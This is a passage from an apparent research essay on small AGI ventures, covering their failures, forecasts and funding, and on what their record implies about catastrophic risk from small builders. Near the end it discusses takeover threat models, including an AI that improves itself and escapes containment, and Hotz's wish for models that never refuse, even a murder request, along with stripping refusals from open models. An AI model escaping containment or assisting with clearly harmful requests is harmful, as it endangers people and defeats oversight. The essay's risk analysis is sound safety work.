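
The project is now worth pursuing if the experiment costs less than $89, since the investor can stop after a bad result. But the experiment has to be informative, and Vicarious's CAPTCHA results provided little evidence about the chance of AGI.

A measure can't make a bad method work, as Numenta found with its own benchmark. The lack of a measure seems to better explain why some ventures kept the same approach for so long than why the approach didn't work.

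Pressure for revenue is a weaker explanation, though it did distract people. Aigo's staff spent years on call centres, and Webmind's financial and document-sorting products did not run directly on the AI Engine, so work on them did little to finish the engine. But ventures with less of this pressure have not obviously done better. GoodAI had its founder's money, SingularityNET had money from its tokens, and Keen has no product. Webmind's problem was partly its own optimism. In early 1999 it accepted less money than its investors wanted to put in, because the founders expected revenue soon, and two years later it ran out of money.

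The founders' attachment to their theories is harder to judge. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost 40 years, and Goertzel and Hawkins have kept their main ideas for more than 20. All three revised many details but not the central idea, which most needed testing. But the researchers who stuck with neural networks through decades of poor results were just as stubborn, and they turned out to be right. Stubbornness is a fault only if the theory is wrong, and it does the most harm when no test could reveal the error.

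The technical bet probably explains more than the other four. The ventures that became frontier labs chose methods that improved with computing power, then found someone to pay for that power. The others had too little computing power to compete with them, but most used methods that no one has shown to improve with more of it. There are too few cases to test this statistically, so it is a judgement, and a success by Oak Lab or the Thousand Brains Project would be a good reason to revise it.

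### Did they do worse than other startups?

The common claim that nine out of ten startups fail isn't true of companies with venture capital, according to Fortune (2017), which cites data from the investment firm Cambridge Associates. Kerr and colleagues studied American startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for investors. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of the total return.

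CB Insights followed more than 1,100 American technology companies that first raised money between 2008 and 2010. By August 2018, 30 percent had been acquired or gone public, and 12 companies, about 1 percent, had reached a $1 billion valuation. About 67 percent had either shut down or become self-sustaining. CB Insights can't tell which, because companies rarely announce that they have closed.

Two of the nine older AGI ventures, or 22 percent, found a buyer. With only nine cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent, so there is no sign that these ventures were less likely than ordinary startups to find one. Two of the nine, DeepMind and OpenAI, became leading companies. That is far more than 1 percent, but it results from how the nine were selected, since DeepMind and OpenAI are documented well enough to include because they succeeded.

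A sale doesn't always make the founders rich. Empirics Asia describes a study by Hall and Woodward in which 35 percent of venture-backed companies were sold or went public, but an estimated 75 percent of founders got nothing from their shares, because some of the sales were so small. Puri and Zarutskie found no evidence that venture investors disguise failures as acquisitions, which is a mild reason not to assume that Vicarious's investors did, though the sale price is still secret.

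The timing of venture capital suits AGI less well. Puri and Zarutskie also found that companies with venture capital are less likely to fail than similar companies without it in the first five years after getting it, but more likely to fail after that. An AGI venture may need much longer than five years. Even ordinary companies now take more than a decade, according to *Venture-Backed Founders Should Expect a Decade-Long Journey* (Walker, 2026). Cycorp survived on contracts, and Goertzel's later projects have relied on volunteers and token buyers.

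### Were the forecasts unusually bad?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. About a third of expert predictions and 39 percent of non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

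*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong because they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert, so Brooks and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession, 54 percent of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers' predictions.

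AGI researchers were also more optimistic than other AI researchers. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, based on predictions made since 2000. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) offers three possible explanations: people underestimate how long their own projects will take, optimists are more likely to enter the field, or AGI researchers know something that others don't. She thinks the second must account for at least some of the difference, but the data were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

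The founders in the table mostly gave even shorter dates. In 2001 Goertzel expected human-level AI in a little over a year, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning for itself in five years, and Carmack gave himself eight years. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation for the popularity of 15 to 25 years: it is soon enough for the work to sound relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong in time to matter. A founder who needs money has an incentive to name an earlier date, while investors are still interested. Phoenix, whose investors had agreed to wait, was one of the few to name a date 15 years away.

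Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well how long a large amount of familiar work will take, such as finishing a video game. They are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Voss treats AGI as grind because he thinks only engineering remains. Carmack knows a great deal about when video games will be finished, but he thinks AGI needs about six more insights, so this knowledge is little help with his 2030 forecast.

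Optimism about the field may still prove more accurate than optimism about one's own company. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose answers implied a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

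GPT-6 Astra came out four months later. If systems like it become reliable in the next few years, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 will look better than their more cautious colleagues' dates. Goertzel, Webmind's other staff and Lenat would still have been badly wrong about their own projects. That would suggest that AGI researchers knew something about how fast AI could advance, but not about who would build it or how.

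### What they left behind

The small ventures and the people around them gave the field its name. Shane Legg is also a personal link between that community and one of today's frontier labs.

Their software has been useful mostly when outsiders could study its inner workings, as Jolicoeur-Martineau did with Sapient's network and Goria did with Monty. Cycorp, which withdrew its free version, has had much less of this kind of influence despite doing far more work.

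A venture that fails to reach its goal can still pay for several years of research that its people continue elsewhere, as Vicarious did for George.

The influence of their ideas is harder to trace. No leading system appears to use Cyc's rules, Numenta's sequence memory or Vicarious's vision model. But the founders chose important problems. Marcus wrote in 2023 that Lenat's task of getting machines to reason about common sense "still must be done", and language models have since done a good deal of it by other means. Hawkins and Voss insisted for years that a machine should keep learning after it is deployed, which large models still do poorly. It is hard to show that the large labs learned about this problem from them, since anyone who uses a language model for long enough will notice it.

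## What the record says about the danger from small builders

None of the small ventures has come close to building a dangerous general AI, so it is tempting to conclude that the next ones won't either. The argument goes like this:

- Small ventures have been trying to build general AI for about 40 years.
- None of them has built a dangerous one.
- Future small builders will resemble past ones.
- So the danger from small builders is low.

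Many of the people who have tried to build general AI weren't trying very hard. Some of the projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted in 2020 were spare-time hobbies, and a hobbyist's failure is poor evidence about what a determined team could do.

It also seems that no venture has built a dangerous general AI while it was small. But DeepMind and OpenAI both started small, and by 2020 had grown too large to count among the survey's small projects. A method that works attracts money, so a successful small venture will usually grow large before it produces anything dangerous. This is partly reassuring, because large organisations are easier to notice, but only if a venture has to grow before it can build something dangerous.

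If a small builder had already caused human extinction, nobody would be here to study the record, so our survival is weak evidence that extinction was unlikely. Smaller disasters would leave witnesses, however, and no small AGI venture seems to have caused one.

### What 53 failures are worth

Fitzgerald and colleagues put 53 projects in their two smallest size classes, some of them university groups. Suppose that each had the same unknown chance, p, of building a dangerous general AI, and that the projects were independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The chance that all 53 fail is (1 − p)⁵³. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is:

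p = 1 − 0.05^(1/53) ≈ 0.055

The 53 failures are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of success as high as 5.5 percent per project. At that rate, we should expect about three successes among the next 53 projects. The record therefore rules out a high success rate for small ventures, which few people expected.

To estimate p rather than only bound it from above, we need a prior, a judgement about how plausible each value of p was before we saw any results. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n failures and no successes, his rule gives the next project a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With n = 53, that is 1/55, or about 1.8 percent.

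Many more people will try, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. With the same prior, the chance that at least one of the next m projects succeeds is m/(n + m + 1). For another 53 projects, this is 53/107, or 49.5 percent.

That number deserves little weight. Laplace's prior gives nearly even odds of at least one success however many projects have failed, as long as the same number try again. After 500 failures, the chance for the next 500 would be 500/1001. The prior was also far too optimistic, since it gave a 98 percent chance that at least one of the first 53 projects would succeed. Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. A sceptic might instead start as if 998 earlier projects had failed.

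| Prior | At least one success in the first 53, before seeing any results | Next project succeeds, after 53 failures | At least one success in the next 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 98% | 1.8% | 49.5% |
| Jeffreys | 92% | 0.9% | 29% |
| As if 998 others had failed | 5.0% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The sceptic learns almost nothing from the record, because 53 failures are unsurprising if the chance of success is one in a thousand. People using the other two priors lower their estimates a lot, but the results are still worrying. The final estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior, and anyone who finds the record very reassuring was probably not very worried before seeing it.

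The projects were not independent either. Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, which shared technology, and ANSNA's creator had previously worked on NARS. If the 53 projects amount to only ten separate ideas, the upper bound rises from 5.5 to 26 percent. The projects were also all limited to the computers and knowledge of their time. If a small team needs hardware that didn't exist until 2025, all 53 were bound to fail by 2020, and their failure can't be used to predict results in 2030. Successes would cluster too, because other builders would copy any published method that worked.

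It may be better to count years instead of projects. Suppose that a simple idea would let a small team build a general AI, and that each year there is a 2 percent chance of someone finding it. The chance of nobody finding it in 40 years is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. If the probability that such an idea exists was originally put at 20 percent, 40 years of failure should lower it only to about 10 percent. The chance of someone finding the idea in the next ten years would then be a little under 2 percent.

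### Copying is easier than inventing

The argument is weakest where it assumes that future builders will resemble past ones. Most of the small ventures sought a new method for building general AI, often because they thought large neural networks were a dead end. Their results suggest that new methods seldom work, but a future builder could follow a method that somebody else has already found.

That route is quickly getting cheaper. In the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another one matched it for 0.04 cents. If prices kept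 falling 13-fold a year, AI work that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 in a year and under $6,000 in two.

Prices may not fall that fast. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score drops 75-fold a year when the score is new, but less than fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an overall fall of five- to tenfold a year. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that part of the fall is a subsidy, because AI companies are selling at a loss. Another pointed out that open-ended work also involves retries and human checking, which are probably not getting cheaper as fast as the AI itself.

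These are the costs of running a model. Estimates for training one vary even more. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* finds that the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls about 16-fold a year by one measure and nearly 60-fold by another. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that training has become exponentially more efficient. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he attributes important gains to better data, including distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's output. If he is right, small builders can catch up quickly in part because the large labs went first. Sapient's $1,472 language model learned partly from answers written by other AI models.

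A small builder may not need to train a model from scratch. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A builder can download one of these, train it further and connect it to other tools.

A future builder will also have AI to help with the research. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research and answered "Not yet", but AI doesn't have to replace researchers completely to multiply what five people can do. However, Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

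### The labs and the defenders get cheaper AI too

A builder who copies others can only match what they have already done, and by then the leaders have advanced further. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend Keen's entire $20 million in less than five hours. Demand for AI chips also exceeds supply, so even a rich newcomer can't immediately buy as many as it wants.

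Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that the frontier companies' own models are getting cheaper at any given level of performance. He is writing about competition from open models, but the falling prices also mean that small builders can't count on a lasting cost advantage over the companies they copy.

Defenders benefit as well. If a small builder can reproduce a dangerous hacking ability a year after a frontier lab, software companies have had that year to use similar AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is encouraging, although the data cover only a few months and one kind of harm. A year's warning also helps more with software flaws, which engineers can fix in days, than with a new virus, because vaccinating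 the world takes much longer.

Know-how is still scarce, but people can take it with them when they leave a lab, as Sutskever did when he founded SSI. Overall, a small builder who copies is more likely than the past ventures to end up with a capable AI, but less likely to be the first to have one.

### The Singularity Institute's seed AI

A builder who starts late could still overtake everyone if its AI rapidly improved itself. *Seed AI* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI" for such a system, which starts out weak and repeatedly rewrites its own code until it reaches or passes human intelligence. The Singularity Institute, where Goertzel was once research director, set out to build one.

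Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology might destroy humanity first. He believed a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would then build an industry around it, starting with tools to help programmers write and debug code. This was a good guess about where AI would be useful, though the coding tools that eventually succeeded came from large neural networks.

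Yudkowsky soon changed the plan. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private research team might be able to design the seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. He had expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, some of them working on publicity. The institute gave its long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" the seed AI in the announcement of its charitable status, which Foresight Institute reproduced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

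The practical work began with a programming language called Flare. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky's hope that Flare would let an AI examine and alter its own source code. Goertzel now has a similar hope for MeTTa. The next month, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, listed very modest first goals for the AI itself, which was meant to surpass people within nine years. The first was for its parts to work separately, and the second was for them to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with the programmers planning every step in advance.

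The institute never produced a seed AI. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's change of focus from accelerating AI to managing its risks to 2005. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it ran an annual conference from 2006 to 2012 and then took its present name. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) called the institute a leader in "studying the impact" of advanced AI. Around that time, Yudkowsky still hoped to run a seed AI once he had worked out the theory of how it should make decisions.

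The seed AI is a weak test of whether a small team can succeed, though it could be counted among the small ventures that missed their dates. The institute largely stopped trying to build it because its founder had come to see an AI with the wrong goals as a catastrophe. This is a rare case of a small builder changing course for safety reasons.

### Can a small team leap ahead?

Yudkowsky also proposed, half in jest, a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. About 1 person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160, and about 1 in 740 has an IQ above 145. At that rate, the threshold would take 22 and a half years to fall from 160 to 145, and the number of people above it would grow about 43-fold. IQ is a crude measure of what a builder needs, but the calculation shows how a slow fall in a task's difficulty can quickly increase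 the number of people able to do it. The calculation leaves out defenders, whose tools also improve.

In their 2008 debate, Robin Hanson argued that a small team was unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else. He thought most progress in technology comes from many small improvements, which spread as people sell, copy or leak them. A team that kept its work secret would have to outdo the rest of the world's researchers while depending on them for most of its tools. AI has so far developed much as Hanson's argument would suggest, with thousands of people improving similar systems and competitors soon catching up. When Sapient did find something useful, one outsider published a smaller and better version within months. But Hanson's argument was about whether a small team could get far ahead, and it is less reassuring about a careless team a year behind the leaders.

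In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a small team with very little computing power could build an AI that rapidly goes from unimpressive to superhuman, a scenario called "brain in a box in a basement". Like Hawkins and George, he starts with the neocortex, which uses roughly the same circuit throughout and learns everything from language to rocket science. The design of the whole brain also has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found, and that large language models don't have it.

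He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, and that tens of thousands of groups could do it once they knew how. He thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to get from the first result that looks relevant to AGI to an AI far more capable than people. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think this depends on the AI improving itself.

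Byrnes expects the change to be so sudden because a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. A language model becomes useful early by copying human writing, but a brain-like AI would look useless for a long time. If it could reach human level by its own efforts, it could probably keep improving.

If Byrnes is right, we should expect modest results like those of Numenta and Vicarious until shortly before somebody succeeds. The record is therefore very little evidence against his view. It doesn't support his view either, since we would see the same results if there were no simple method to find, or if people could find one but needed a huge computer to run it.

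Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, though he lists a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points out that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but were hard to discover, and thinks the missing method may be similar. This comparison weakens his case, because he expects language models to remain research tools in the same category as search engines, and OpenAI has since disclosed an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If AI can solve problems like this, it may also find his missing method, and large labs can use far more AI in the search than small builders can.

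Another objection, from a commenter on *Foom and doom 1* at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is that the first version of any new method will probably be inefficient, so a group with a large cluster of computers should get it working first. The commenter expects such a group to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another commenter sees about a 3 percent chance that a team with fewer than 32 high-end chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. That estimate is much lower than Byrnes would give, but not negligible.

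In his more general vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials such as glass and metal. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large facilities, but nobody knew this before doing the physics.

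The harmless record of the 53 projects can't rule out a rare disaster. Likewise, a run of harmless draws from Bostrom's urn of possible inventions can't rule out a rare black ball, a technology that would destroy civilisation. The urn gives no particular reason to think that AI is a black ball, though. Bostrom's remedies, which include far more surveillance and stronger global government, could also be very dangerous in the wrong hands. They make more sense if one small group could cause a global disaster than if it would need a data centre to do so.

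### Would anyone notice?

Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for the public position of each of the 72 projects on AGI safety. They classed 18 as active, meaning the project had dedicated safety work, and 12 as moderate, meaning it acknowledged the issue but did not work on it. Another 4 dismissed the concerns as mistaken, and the remaining 38 had no identifiable position.

The silence of the 38 projects does not show that they were reckless. Some may have been doing safety work privately, and a hobbyist whose program can barely run has little to make safe. Companies were somewhat more engaged with safety than universities. Among projects based only in companies, 19 of 42 had active or moderate engagement, compared with 5 of 13 based only in universities. Susaro and the company Monad acknowledged possible risks but thought them implausible if people built AGI correctly. This is not very helpful,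 because the same is true of most machines. The larger worry is that a project without a safety plan might get much further than its builders expected, and they would then have to write one in a hurry.

Outsiders would also have to know that the project existed. GCRI's 2017 search missed 19 active projects that were publicly visible and 6 that were not. Most of the projects it missed were tiny. Of the 39 projects that were new in 2020, 37 belonged to the two smallest size classes, so the search was worst at finding the small projects that matter here.

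The survey's guess of about six unseen projects in 2020 is probably too low, because it is based only on the six hidden projects from 2017 that later put up websites. If half of all hidden projects put up a website within three years, there were about 12 hidden projects in 2017. If only one in ten did, there were about 60. Most companies eventually want customers or investors, but somebody planning to cause harm has good reason to stay hidden.

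Large data centres are easier to find than small teams. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and power use on that scale is hard to conceal. A single gaming card is easy to conceal, so if Byrnes is right, watching data centres would help only slightly. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention several proposals for global surveillance to find secret AGI projects, including Goertzel's suggestion that a limited AGI could do the watching, which would require somebody to build a trustworthy AGI first.

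In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects published at least some code, and five more supplied it on request. Publishing code lets outsiders inspect it for dangers, but it also lets anyone continue the work after the developers have stopped.

### The chance of success and the harm if it comes

The record tells us only about one part of the risk:

risk = P(a small builder succeeds) × P(catastrophe, given success)

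Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a small builder creates a superhuman AI in the next decade, and a 10 percent chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected death toll would be about 8 million, so it would be worth a lot of effort to prevent. Someone who thinks that such an AI would be easy to control might put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10. Two people who agree about every venture in the record could therefore disagree about the danger by a factor of 1,000.

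Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a more detailed model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, in which an AI that improves itself causes a catastrophe only if six conditions hold: superintelligence is possible, someone creates the initial AI, people fail to contain it, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing, including other AIs, deters it. The history of small ventures is mainly evidence about whether they can create the initial AI. The other conditions depend on how such an AI would behave and on how well the rest of the world has prepared.

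Even if they fail, small builders could also add to the danger by making larger projects hurry. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and others in which the risk is greater when there are more projects and when they have similar capabilities, because each then gains more by neglecting safety. This effect is probably minor for now, since a large developer such as Anthropic is unlikely to skip a safety test for fear that a small one such as Aigo might overtake it.

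A small builder may not need AGI to do harm. George Hotz, who runs the small hardware company comma and writes as geohot, doesn't believe that AI could suddenly take over the world. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he points out that making a chip takes three months, even with people barely involved, and that an AI would have to wait too. But he also wants people to have AI that runs on their own machines and never refuses a request, even for help with a murder. He is right that an assistant controlled by a large company may serve the company before the user. Still, someone who removed the refusals from a capable open model could do a good deal of damage, and would not appear in any count of AGI ventures.
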